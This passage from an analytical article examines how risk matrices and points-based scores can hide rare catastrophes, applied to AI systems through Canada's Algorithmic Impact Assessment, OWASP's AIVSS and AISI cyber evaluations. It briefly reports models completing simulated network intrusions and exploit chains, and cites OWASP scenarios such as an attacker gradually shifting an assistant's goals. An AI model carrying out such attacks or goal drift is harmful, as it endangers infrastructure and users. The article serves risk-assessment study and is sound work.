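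Under that colouring the whole bottom row is green because it includes probabilities close to zero, so a hazard in the lowest probability category is rated low however severe it is. For example, a hazard with the maximum severity of 1 and a probability of 0.001 has an expected loss of 0.001. One with 0.3 for both has an expected loss of 0.09 and belongs in the green corner cell. Colouring the first hazard's cell red would rank it above a risk 90 times larger. If an organisation marks every catastrophic cell red as a precaution, the colours no longer follow expected loss.

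The proof assumes that severity has a maximum, but many real matrices have an open-ended top category. A cell for improbable catastrophes can then contain risks with negligible expected losses and risks with enormous ones, so neither a green nor a red rating is reliable for that cell.

### A reversal with numbers

JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, who describe an oil industry risk matrix whose top severity category covers every loss above $20 million. A $50 billion loss, on the scale of BP's from the Macondo blowout, would get the same severity score as one just over $20 million. Cox calls this "range compression".

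On this matrix, a loss of $5 million to $20 million scores 5 and anything larger scores 6. A probability above 40% scores 6, and 1% or less is the lowest category, which we can score as 1. Here are two invented hazards:

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Scores | Product | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 50% | $10 million | 6 and 5 | 30 | $5 million |
| Blowout | 0.5% | $50 billion | 1 and 6 | 6 | $250 million |

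The blowout has 50 times the expected loss but one-fifth of the score. Adding the scores narrows the gap (7 against 11) but still wrongly ranks the blowout lower.

Cox found that reversals can become so common that a matrix does worse than random guessing. This can happen when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe hazards are rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example, in which each hazard's frequency equals a constant minus its severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75, and a two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 is rated Medium because its severity is high. One with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is rated Low because it is low on both scales. Their expected losses (frequency times severity)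 are 0.035 and 0.14, so the Low hazard's is four times the Medium hazard's. Every Medium hazard on this line has a smaller expected loss than every Low one, so the matrix ranks all such pairs wrongly, while random guessing would rank about half of them correctly.

In this example the matrix overrates the rare, severe hazard, whereas the oil matrix underrates the blowout. They differ because Cox's severity scale stops at 1, so the worst possible event is only two and a half times as bad as one rated 0.4. In the oil example, the $50 billion blowout is 5,000 times as bad as the equipment failure. Cox's theorem therefore shows that matrices can misrank rare catastrophes, but not that they always rank them too low.

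For tail risks, likelihood and severity are normally negatively correlated. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that safety work concentrates on hazards with serious consequences and makes them rarer. A product that frequently killed thousands of people would also not stay on the market for long. A typical risk register therefore contains a mixture of frequent nuisances and rare disasters.

To see how much this matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for twelve infection hazards from blood transfusions in Canada, using data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category. However, expected losses within the Low category differed by a factor of 1,000. A reversal appeared only after the researchers added four invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the real ones. They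 concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case.

Their result depends on how they rated severity. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and TT virus, which they treated as causing minimal harm, a severity of 10. With frequencies of 1 in a million and 3 in 10, HIV's expected loss is 0.1 and TT virus's is 3. Someone who thought HIV was a million times as bad as TT virus, rather than 10,000 times, would rank HIV as the greater risk. The "true" ranking that critics use to judge a matrix can therefore depend heavily on judgment too.

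Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found another way to reverse a ranking. Of 30 petroleum papers they reviewed, 25 gave worse hazards higher scores and five gave them lower ones. This choice can change the ranking when analysts multiply scores. On scales from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, a hazard rated 3 and 3 scores 9 and ranks above one rated 5 and 1, which scores 5. If 1 is the worst instead, the first hazard is still rated 3 and 3, and the second is rated 1 and 5. The products are still 9 and 5, but the lower product is now the worse one, so the extreme hazard ranks first. Sums don't have this flaw, because reversing both scales also reverses the order of the totals.

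### What people do with the ratings

Cox's arithmetic assumes that people use the categories as intended. Hubbard found that about 75% of answers on a five-point scale are a 3 or a 4, according to Eight to Late. In practice, the scale then has mostly two levels, and many rankings depend on whether an assessor chose a 3 or a 4. Hubbard and Evans later extended the criticism to all common scoring methods that rely on judgment, in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010).

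Verbal labels also cause problems. Budescu (2016) notes that people interpret phrases such as "unlikely" very differently, and that failing to realise this creates "an illusion of communication". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, tries to prevent this with a table that defines "unlikely" as below 33% and "very likely" as above 90%. Such a table may not be enough. Hubbard cites *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, in which Budescu, Broomell and Por found large differences in how people read these terms even when they had guidelines.

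The best experimental evidence on how people read a matrix is in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), which reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in Britain. Participants saw one or two flood risks, already placed in their categories, and answered 18 comparison questions, such as which of two risks had its likelihood cut the most. The matrix was modelled on the UK's National Risk Register, in which each step up in likelihood category means a fivefold increase in likelihood.

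In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw one of three matrix designs or a short paragraph of text. Those with the standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 questions correctly and those with the text 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those with a "logarithmic" matrix, whose cells grow larger towards the high-risk corner, averaged 7.75, which was slightly but significantly better than text. These are poor results for a format whose main selling point is that people can take it in at a glance.

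The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, tested the labels. Some people saw categories numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups read that each step meant a fivefold increase. The average score was 7.6 with the first set of numbers and 10.4 with the second. The improvement remained when the researchers left out questions whose answers people could read off the new labels. The grid contributed little to the improvement, because people who saw the new numbers in text with a separate key scored 10.9, slightly above the 10.3 for a standard matrix with the same numbers and key.

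So people who know that a scale is logarithmic still tend to treat a 5 as slightly more than a 4, unless the numbers make the difference obvious. Designers can easily fix much of this, although even with the best version, people answered only about 11 of 18 questions correctly. The experiments are also limited because most participants had never used a risk matrix before, and nobody had to rate a hazard, the task on which the hospital teams in Shebl's study disagreed so badly.

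The colours in a risk matrix may cause further errors. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Which risk should I fix?* that people favoured actions that moved a risk into a cell of another colour, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. They advise leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

### Are the critics attacking bad matrices?

Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, thinks many critics blame the tool for the way people use it. In *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2023) argues that a matrix is one input to an assessment and can still help people think through or present a risk. In another article, Talbot complains that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example. Cox recommended using matrices with caution and explaining the judgments behind them, and did not call for a ban.

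Better design answers some of the criticism. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a scheme for drinking water in Alberta in which assessors score frequency and consequence numerically, and the product determines where a hazard goes on the matrix. This probably avoids worse-than-random rankings, provided the scores are sound. One engineer who replied to Eight to Late's post on Cox's theorem said that a crewed spaceflight programme defines all five levels of each axis in specific engineering terms. Definitions like these reduce disagreement between assessors, but in any matrix, two very different hazards in the same cell still can't be told apart.

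Talbot also notes that quantitative analysis has weaknesses. Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the result, and a figure with three decimal places can look far more certain than it is. These weaknesses are serious for rare events, whose probabilities may be little better than guesses. But replacing a guessed probability with the category "unlikely" doesn't make it more accurate. A range of probabilities at least shows readers how uncertain the analyst is.

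As with the RPN, some defenders value the discussion more than the score. Vatanpour and colleagues, who confirmed part of Cox's critique, would keep matrices for this reason, as long as people use them to inform decisions and not to make them. But users' satisfaction is weak evidence that the ratings are good. Hubbard, replying to Eight to Late, warned that even completely ineffective methods can have a strong placebo effect, leaving users convinced that they work.

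Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published studies showing that matrices improve risk decisions and found none. Their search does not prove that matrices make decisions worse, and neither do Cox's mathematical results or Sutherland's experiments, which tested comprehension. But matrices lack the kind of support that Dawes had for sums, which came from comparing predictions with outcomes. An organisation could test a points total for AI systems in the same way for common harms, such as privacy breaches or wrongly refused benefits, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

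## Why can a sum of points hide a rare catastrophe?

We can work out how a points total would score a catastrophe even without past outcomes to test it against. A total can miss a catastrophic risk because other items dilute the dangerous one, the formula ignores how items interact, the top category has no upper limit, or the danger is not on the list. These faults need different repairs. The figures below are illustrative, except for the published test results.

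### Dilution

One item can change an additive total by at most its share of the weights. On the invented 20-item questionnaire, where all weights are equal, that share is 5%, or 5 of the 100 points. If a committee adds 30 questions about routine matters, the mass-casualty item's share falls to 2%.

System A, from the earlier example, scored 24 and was rated "low risk". System B gets 3 on all twenty items, so its total is 60, which is rated "high".

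Suppose each extra point on an item means ten times the expected annual loss. On an ordinary item, a 1 means $1,000 a year and a 3 means $100,000. On the mass-casualty item, a 3 means $1 million a year and a 5 means $100 million. An attack that would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year has an expected loss of $100 million a year.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
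| Mass-casualty item | 5 points | 3 points |
| Each of the other nineteen items | 1 point | 3 points |
| Total score | 24 (low) | 60 (high) |
| Expected yearly loss, mass-casualty item | $100,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected yearly loss, other items | $19,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Total expected yearly loss | $100,019,000 | $2,900,000 |

System A has about 34 times the expected loss of system B but less than half the score. This comparison doesn't depend much on the exact probability of the attack. With the other figures unchanged, A has the higher expected loss as long as the yearly chance of the attack is above about 1 in 350,000.

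The example depends on where the bands lie. A is near the top of the lowest band, and two more points on any of the items would make it "moderate". But to reach "very high", it would need to average more than 3.7 on the other nineteen items, so the assessor would have to find serious problems on almost all of them.

No choice of positive weights rules out this kind of masking. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a short proof for software that reads invoices and bank statements, where higher scores are better. If a critical measure has 5% of the weight, a program that scores zero on it and is perfect on everything else averages 0.95. A program that scores 0.9 on everything averages 0.9 and ranks lower, although it is far better on the critical measure. A similar example exists for any positive weights, though a heavier weight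 on the critical measure reduces the gap on that measure that the average can hide. Lonkar would still use averages to rank programs that have already passed a separate test on each critical measure.

Averages also hide weak spots in real AI safety tests. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated working situation, then scored the answers for safety. When they counted only the worst result for each item instead of the average, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B both averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were 36 and 50.

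Some of that fall is automatic, because the lowest of several results can't be above their average. The difference between the two models is more informative. Even the worst-case score is an average over many items, so one disastrous answer would barely change it.

### Interaction

Many catastrophes happen only if several things go right for the attacker. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk as the frequency of attempts, times the chance that every step succeeds, times the harm. They point out that a capability below the level of concern on its own may exceed it when combined with another.

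For an attack with five steps, the chance of success is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each p is the chance of completing that step once the earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose an AI system gives an attacker a 0.9 chance on four of the steps but only 0.01 on the fifth. The attack succeeds 0.66% of the time. If a new version raises the fifth chance to 0.9, the attack succeeds 59% of the time, 90 times as often. A score that gives one point for each step the system can usually complete rises from 4 to 5.

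The effect of improving the fifth step also depends on the other four. If each of those had a 0.1 chance of success, the same improvement would raise the attack's chance of success from 1 in a million to 90 in a million. The attack would still become 90 times as likely, but the absolute increase would be 1/6,561 as large as before. An additive score gives the improvement one point in both cases.

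In Dawes's ellipse experiment, a plain sum closely tracked a formula built from products of two factors. Sums approximate longer products less well. If three factors are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, their sum has a correlation of 0.96 with the ellipse formula. The product of five such factors has a correlation of only 0.72 with their sum.

A test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows this effect. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version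 of Mythos Preview finished six of ten.

AISI and its US counterpart found a similar pattern for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in a joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The most capable US models reached 28.5 steps on average, and the best of them finished six or seven times in ten.

Completions can rise much faster than steps because finishing requires success on every step. If a system has a 95% chance of success on each of 32 steps and stops at its first failure, it completes about 15 steps on average and finishes 19% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes about 23 and finishes 52% of the time.

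Ten attempts per model are too few for precise rates, and the simulated network has no defenders. The step counts did provide some warning, since an average of 16 out of 32 steps already showed that a model could get halfway.

Partial credit can still misrepresent how close a model is to causing serious harm. ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, gives credit for intermediate stages of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever reaching the final stage, where an attacker can run any code. The most capable models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

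In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that their main concern about Mythos Preview was its ability to both produce the parts of an attack and join them into a complete one. Mythos Preview reached the final stage for 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model they tested with the same setup reached it for any.

### Capped categories

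Many severity scales, like the one in the oil industry matrix, have no upper limit on their top category. If that category begins at 50 deaths, an accident that kills 50 people and one that kills a million both get 5 points, although the second kills 20,000 times as many. Designers sometimes limit the inputs on purpose, as in *CORTEX* (2025), a risk index for AI systems that keeps every input between 0 and 1 so that scores stay comparable.

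How much information the cap loses depends on how harm varies within the top category. A common model for losses with a few enormous cases is the Pareto distribution, where the chance that a loss L exceeds some size x is:

P(L > x) = (m/x)^α

The smallest possible loss is m, and the exponent α sets how quickly large losses become rare. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. Take m as 50 deaths and α as 1.1:

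1. The average loss is αm/(α − 1), which is 11 × 50 = 550 deaths.
2. The worst 1% of events begin where (50/x)^1.1 = 0.01, at about 3,290 deaths.
3. The average above any starting point is again 11 times that point, so the worst 1% average about 36,200 deaths.
4. They contribute 0.01 × 36,200 = 362 of the 550 expected deaths, or about 66%.

One event in a hundred therefore accounts for two-thirds of the expected loss, but every event in the category gets the same rating. An analyst who treated them all as 50-death events would estimate only one-eleventh of the true expected loss.

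The result depends heavily on the exponent. The share of the worst 1% is 0.01^(1 − 1/α), which falls to 22% for an exponent of 1.5 and 10% for an exponent of 2. Nobody knows the right exponent for AI disasters, or whether they follow a Pareto distribution at all. A Pareto distribution also has no maximum, but capping each loss at 8 billion deaths, roughly the world's population, lowers the share only from 66% to about 60%.

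Past events are a poor guide to such a tail. A record of 50 events has about a 61% chance of containing none of the worst 1%, so its average would probably be far too low. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. An organisation that sets its top category by its worst past accident makes this mistake.

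### Missing items

Without the mass-casualty question, System A scores 19 out of 95, or 20%, and is rated "low risk". It would get the same 19 points if it were incapable of helping with an attack. A danger missing from the questionnaire adds no points, so a reader can't tell from the total whether the system is safe or was never assessed for that danger.

Even a zero on a listed item can mean that assessors tested the danger thoroughly, tried a few examples or assumed that it didn't apply. Lonkar shows that testers need about 2,995 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million for a rate below 1 in a million. Lonkar also recommends recording "missing" and "not applicable" as separate answers instead of leaving both blank. That would help with unanswered questions, but the checklist would still lack any question nobody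 thought to include.

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined and those that "God alone knows". Assessors can write questions only about the first two groups. To shrink the third, Carpenter and colleagues suggest that teams regularly write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate each one's probability and cost, but this could never show that no unimagined catastrophes remain.

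Readers may not notice what a risk score leaves out. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their online dashboard of AI risk scores. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small, and the researchers measured people's confidence rather than their understanding.

### What better weights and interaction terms would fix

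Giving an item more weight can fix its dilution, but it dilutes the other items. If designers raise the weight of the mass-casualty item from 1 to 61, it has 76% of the total weight, and a 5 on that item puts any system in the top band. But a system with 0 on that item and the worst possible answer on all the others would then score just under 24% and count as "low risk".

The method also works for at most three dangers at a time. An item needs more than 25% of the weight to lift a system out of the lowest band by itself, and four such items would need more than 100%.

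Steeply rising points avoid that limit. If each rating is worth ten times the one below, a single 5 on any item is worth five times as much as twenty 3s. The designers would have to set new cut-offs and define the ratings so that only a true catastrophe gets a 5. Otherwise, a 5 for poor record-keeping would count as much as a 5 for a weapon.

Another option is to report a second number. *AURA* (2025), a scoring method for AI agents, supplements its weighted sum with a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread, because one or two dangers can account for most of a low average. The standard deviation of the ratings is 0.87 for system A and 0 for system B, so a measure of spread would distinguish them. A reader who saw the larger spread would know to look for a high rating, but not whether it was for weapons or paperwork.

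Interaction terms can account for combinations by adding points when two or more items are high together, for example by multiplying their ratings. But choosing the terms is difficult because twenty items form 190 pairs and 15,504 groups of five. By Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 to 20 cases per factor, fitting weights for the items and all the pairs would take 3,150 to 4,200 AI systems with known outcomes, and groups of five would take far more.

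Designers who know the steps of an attack can multiply the steps' chances or add their logarithms. A sum of logarithms works for a single chain of steps, but if two routes lead to the same disaster, the overall chance depends on two separate products, and one sum can't represent both.

Neither weights nor interaction terms do much to fix capped categories, because both multiply the same 5 points whether the disaster would kill 50 people or a million. Designers could base the weight on the category's average harm, but the score would then be right only on average and wrong for almost every individual hazard. Adding categories is a better solution, since eight of them, each spanning a tenfold range, would cover disasters from 50 deaths to 5 billion.

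Changing the formula after the assessor has chosen a category is less useful. *SHARP* (2026), a method for scoring social harms in language models' answers, uses a logarithm to convert ratings with a fixed maximum into points with no maximum. For example, if safety is 1 minus the harm rating, the negative logarithm of safety is 4.6 for a harm rating of 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999. The logarithm separates two very bad cases only if the assessor gave them different ratings.

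Neither weights nor interaction terms can account for a danger that is missing from the checklist. Weights multiply the points on listed items, and interaction terms combine those points with each other, but a missing danger has no points. Using the worst rating as the overall score fails for the same reason, since the worst listed rating may be a 1. A cut-off low enough to flag the system would also flag every harmless system with the same total.

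### When dangerous traits occur together

A total can still indicate danger, even one the checklist omits, if that danger usually comes with traits on the list. Suppose a system that scores 5 on the mass-casualty item typically scores 3 on every other item. Its total is 62, which is "high", and without the mass-casualty item it still scores 57 out of 95, or 60%.

Interaction also matters less when the chances of success on every step rise together. If the chance on each of an attack's five steps rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the sum rises from 2.5 to 4.5, while the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 3% to 59%. The sum badly understates the increase, but it still ranks the two systems correctly.

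How well this works depends on the correlation between traits. If every pair among twenty equally variable traits has a correlation of r, the correlation between one trait and the sum of the other nineteen is:

r√19 / √(1 + 18r)

For r = 0.79, the result is 0.88, so the sum would predict the omitted trait well. For r = 0.33, the result is 0.55, and if the traits are unrelated, it is zero.

General abilities tend to rise together. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the scores of 96 AI model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

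Hacking skill may develop as a model gains other abilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI report, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A questionnaire about those three abilities might have given a high total before anyone thought to ask about hacking.

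Part of this pattern arises because newer models are better at almost everything. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half the variation in the main dimension, so the warning is weaker when an assessor compares models from the same month. The pattern may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the share of variation explained by one dimension fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived. However, the 64% figure comes from only four models, and Zhu found a strong common dimension in a much larger and more recent sample.

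The correlations are lower for traits closer to misuse. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured three stages of misuse in twelve commercial models, found correlations of only 0.33 to 0.56 between the stages, and decided against combining them into one score. *PropensityBench* (2025) also found only a weak link between models' general ability and their tendency to take unsafe actions.

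These studies all measured models, whereas most of the items in the 20-item questionnaire are about how an organisation runs a project. There is little reason to expect a model's ability to help with an attack to correlate with poor record-keeping or weak privacy protection. The correlation could even be negative, because a company that can afford to build the most capable models can also afford a good compliance department. Such a company would get 1s on the ordinary items, as system A did.

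## What do today's AI questionnaires do with a danger nobody listed?

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and a newer scoring system for AI agents both add up points. Their designers were concerned with wrongful decisions and software flaws rather than mass-casualty attacks, so neither shows how well a score designed for such attacks could do. But their arithmetic and their rules for questions an assessor can't answer are public, so readers can work out how each would treat a rare catastrophe.

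### Canada's points for government decisions

Canadian federal departments complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's assessment when they start designing an automated decision system, and again before putting it into use. The government's open data portal includes results for a veterans' mental health benefit and for the recognition of vaccination records in ArriveCAN. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the national police and the employment and transport agencies have also used the assessment.

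The 65 risk questions fall into six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the 169 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The impact area covers the harm the system could do to people's rights, health, income or environment, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The worst answers to all 20 questions add up to 31% of the points, slightly less than the data area's share. That score alone is only Level II, "moderate impact". To reach Level IV, which starts at 76%, the project would need another 77 of the 117 points in the other areas. A project with no impact points and the maximum everywhere else would score 69%, which is Level III, "high impact".

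Few real projects would come near these extremes. A decision that can ruin someone's health or income usually also uses personal data, so points in several areas tend to rise together.

That is less likely for an unusual project. Suppose a department automates permits to import dangerous pathogens. A wrong approval could, very rarely, contribute to an outbreak. But the system would handle few applications, use little personal data and serve mostly laboratories. The average question is worth 2.6 points, so even if the outbreak risk added the maximum on three average questions, the score would rise by about 8 points, or 5% of the total.

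Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. A department can deduct 15% from its risk score if it gets at least 80% of these points (62 or more), and nothing if it gets fewer. The deduction lowers a project with 130 risk points (77%) to 110.5 (65%), which moves it from Level IV to Level III.

The deduction applies to the whole score, whichever risks the measures address. Audit trails and privacy safeguards therefore offset points for harm to health, which is another form of compensation. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points, so a department can qualify for the deduction without earning any consultation points. However, a 15% deduction can never lower a project by more than one level.

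### A score for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has a scoring system for AI agents (AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails or running code) called the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The current version dates from March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

An assessor starts with a flaw's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for the severity of software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. The assessor then adds points for the traits of the agent that has the flaw:

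Added points = (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS score = (B + added points) × M

- **B** is the CVSS base score.
- **F** is the sum of ten traits, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They are autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changeable identity, work with other agents and self-modification.
- **T**, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical.
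- **M**, the mitigation factor, is 1.00 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and anything from 9.0 is Critical.

The first bracket gives the most extra points to flaws with low base scores. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant over several conversations. As a software flaw this scores 2.1, or Low, but the assistant's memory, opacity and other traits raise it to 7.1, or High. OWASP advises limiting what the agent can do in such cases, since a patch would leave most of the risk in place.

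The ten traits, however, form an equally weighted sum. Take a flaw with a base score of 4.0, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no safeguards, in two different agents. The first gets 1 for autonomy, tools and language, and 0 for everything else. It can act on critical systems without human approval, has powerful tools and takes its orders in plain language. The second gets 0.5 for all ten traits, so it acts alone only in non-critical or test settings, and its tools are restricted. The scores are:

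- First agent: 4.0 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.97 = 5.7
- Second agent: 4.0 + 6 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 6.9

The restricted agent scores higher. OWASP itself names autonomy, tools and language as the three traits that most influence tool misuse, the first risk on its list, but the formula doesn't use that information.

Real agents with three full traits would seldom score zero on the other seven. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the trait sums all lie between 6.5 and 9.5. That makes the reversal less likely in practice, but it also means the sum does little to distinguish agents.

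OWASP warns that its scores "are not interval data", because the steps between them may be unequal. It tells users not to average scores and to treat two scores in the same band as equivalent. By that rule the agents above are equally urgent, since both are Medium. This avoids ranking the restricted agent first, but it still doesn't rank the more dangerous one first. A small disagreement between assessors can also change an agent's band. If a second assessor gave the restricted agent 1 instead of 0.5 on a single trait, its score would rise to 7.2, which is High.

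Four of OWASP's examples show what happens near the top of the scale:

| What happens | Base score | Trait sum | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker takes over a coordinating agent, and data leaks and disappears | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| An attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| A water treatment agent shuts off a city's supply | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| An attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

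The loss of a city's water scores slightly below the extortion of one executive. This is partly sensible, because the water attack requires access to the local network and a highly trusted device, while the extortionist can work over the internet. But the water attack also loses points because it involves no data theft, and its impact ratings stop at High. A company's loss of one important system can get the same High rating for availability as a city's loss of water. The categories are capped here too, and the 10-point maximum leaves little room to correct for that.

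All ten of AIVSS's worked examples score High or Critical, but they all assume weak or no safeguards. With strong safeguards, the highest possible score is 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is Medium, and the water attack scores 6.1. OWASP chose 0.67 provisionally, to show that no safeguard removes all the risk, and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience. The effect of real safeguards on expected loss varies much more than this multiplier does. An assessor could reasonably call safeguards strong whether they stop 90% or 99% of attacks, but the former leave 10% of the expected loss and the latter leave 1%.

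### When the assessor doesn't know

The two systems have opposite rules for missing information. Canada's Secretariat wants departments to answer every question, but tells them to "select the lowest score option" if they don't know an answer. A sample question in the Government of Canada's public code for a prototype of the tool gives 3 points for Yes and 0 for No, so on a question like this, "we don't know" counts as No.

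If a department has 35 points and can't answer five such questions, its score under the rule stays at 35, or 21%, which is Level I. If the true answer to all five is Yes, the score should be 50, or 30%, which is Level II. A department that investigates can therefore end up with a higher level, and more obligations, than one that doesn't.

The rule may be practical, since departments first complete the form at the start of the design phase, when many answers don't exist yet, and they can correct the score in the second assessment. But the first score guides how much consultation and mitigation they must do until then. Higher levels also bring stricter peer review and more human involvement in decisions. A project with many unknowns could miss some of the scrutiny that would have resolved them.

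Under OWASP's rules, uncertainty raises the score. Assessors must assume that safeguards are weak or absent unless they can show otherwise. The default threat multiplier is 0.97, almost the same as for a flaw that attackers are already using. Opacity is one of the ten traits, so an agent whose decisions nobody can trace also gets extra points.

The weak spot is the multiplier of 0.50 for theoretical flaws. With no safeguards, a flaw with a base score of 4.0 in an agent with a trait sum of 8 scores 8.8, or High, if attackers are using it, but 6.4, or Medium, if nobody knows of an exploit. Every new type of attack starts out without a known exploit, so halving the added points lowers the score in exactly the cases where experience is least informative. The discount may still be reasonable for ordinary flaws, many of which attackers never use. The lowest occurrence rating on the older FMEA scales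 also underrates new types of failure.

OWASP's own reasoning is also a reason to doubt the discount. OWASP sets the default at 0.97 partly because AI agents can increasingly turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. If so, some flaws may not stay theoretical for long after someone describes them.

Ratings of AI companies' safety policies use a third rule, under which an unmentioned practice counts as a failure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. A higher score is better here, and a practice that a company doesn't mention gets 0%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

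This rule can underrate a company that does more than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues accept that because they think companies should document these practices publicly. The rule gives companies a reason to fill the gaps, whereas a Canadian department can leave an answer unknown without hurting its score. The ratings measure whether a company has made a commitment, but not whether the commitment is any good or whether the company keeps it. A company could therefore define its danger thresholds clearly, set them far too high and still score well.

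### When the form has no question

Cautious defaults for blank answers can't help with a danger that isn't on the form, because the form has no question about it. The Secretariat acknowledges that departments can't fully anticipate a system's risks during development, and it requires them to review their assessments on a schedule. It suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV, among others. A system rated Level I because the form omits its main danger may therefore get fewer reviews, and each review would use the same questions.

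The questions change over time. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had 51 risk questions and 34 on mitigation, and the current one has 65 and 41. Some protections also apply at every level, including monitoring of the system's results and legal advice before development. Monitoring may well reveal an unlisted problem that affects many people, such as a benefit system that keeps rejecting valid claims, but it is much less likely to give warning of a disaster that happens once.

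AIVSS needs a known flaw to start from. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to help plan an attack, and the agent gives expert help. The software may have worked exactly as built, so there might be no flaw to score. OWASP's descriptions of its ten core risks include some "future unknowns", but these are attack techniques that someone has already thought of, even if few people have documented them.

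The trait sum is more useful for unlisted dangers. Autonomy, powerful tools and self-modification make many kinds of failure worse, including some that nobody has described, and an assessor can score these traits without knowing which failure will happen. OWASP also tells assessors to look for risks that appear only when several agents, tools or workflows operate together. They have to use judgment for this, because the formula has no term for such combinations. The project is developing decision trees to use alongside the score.

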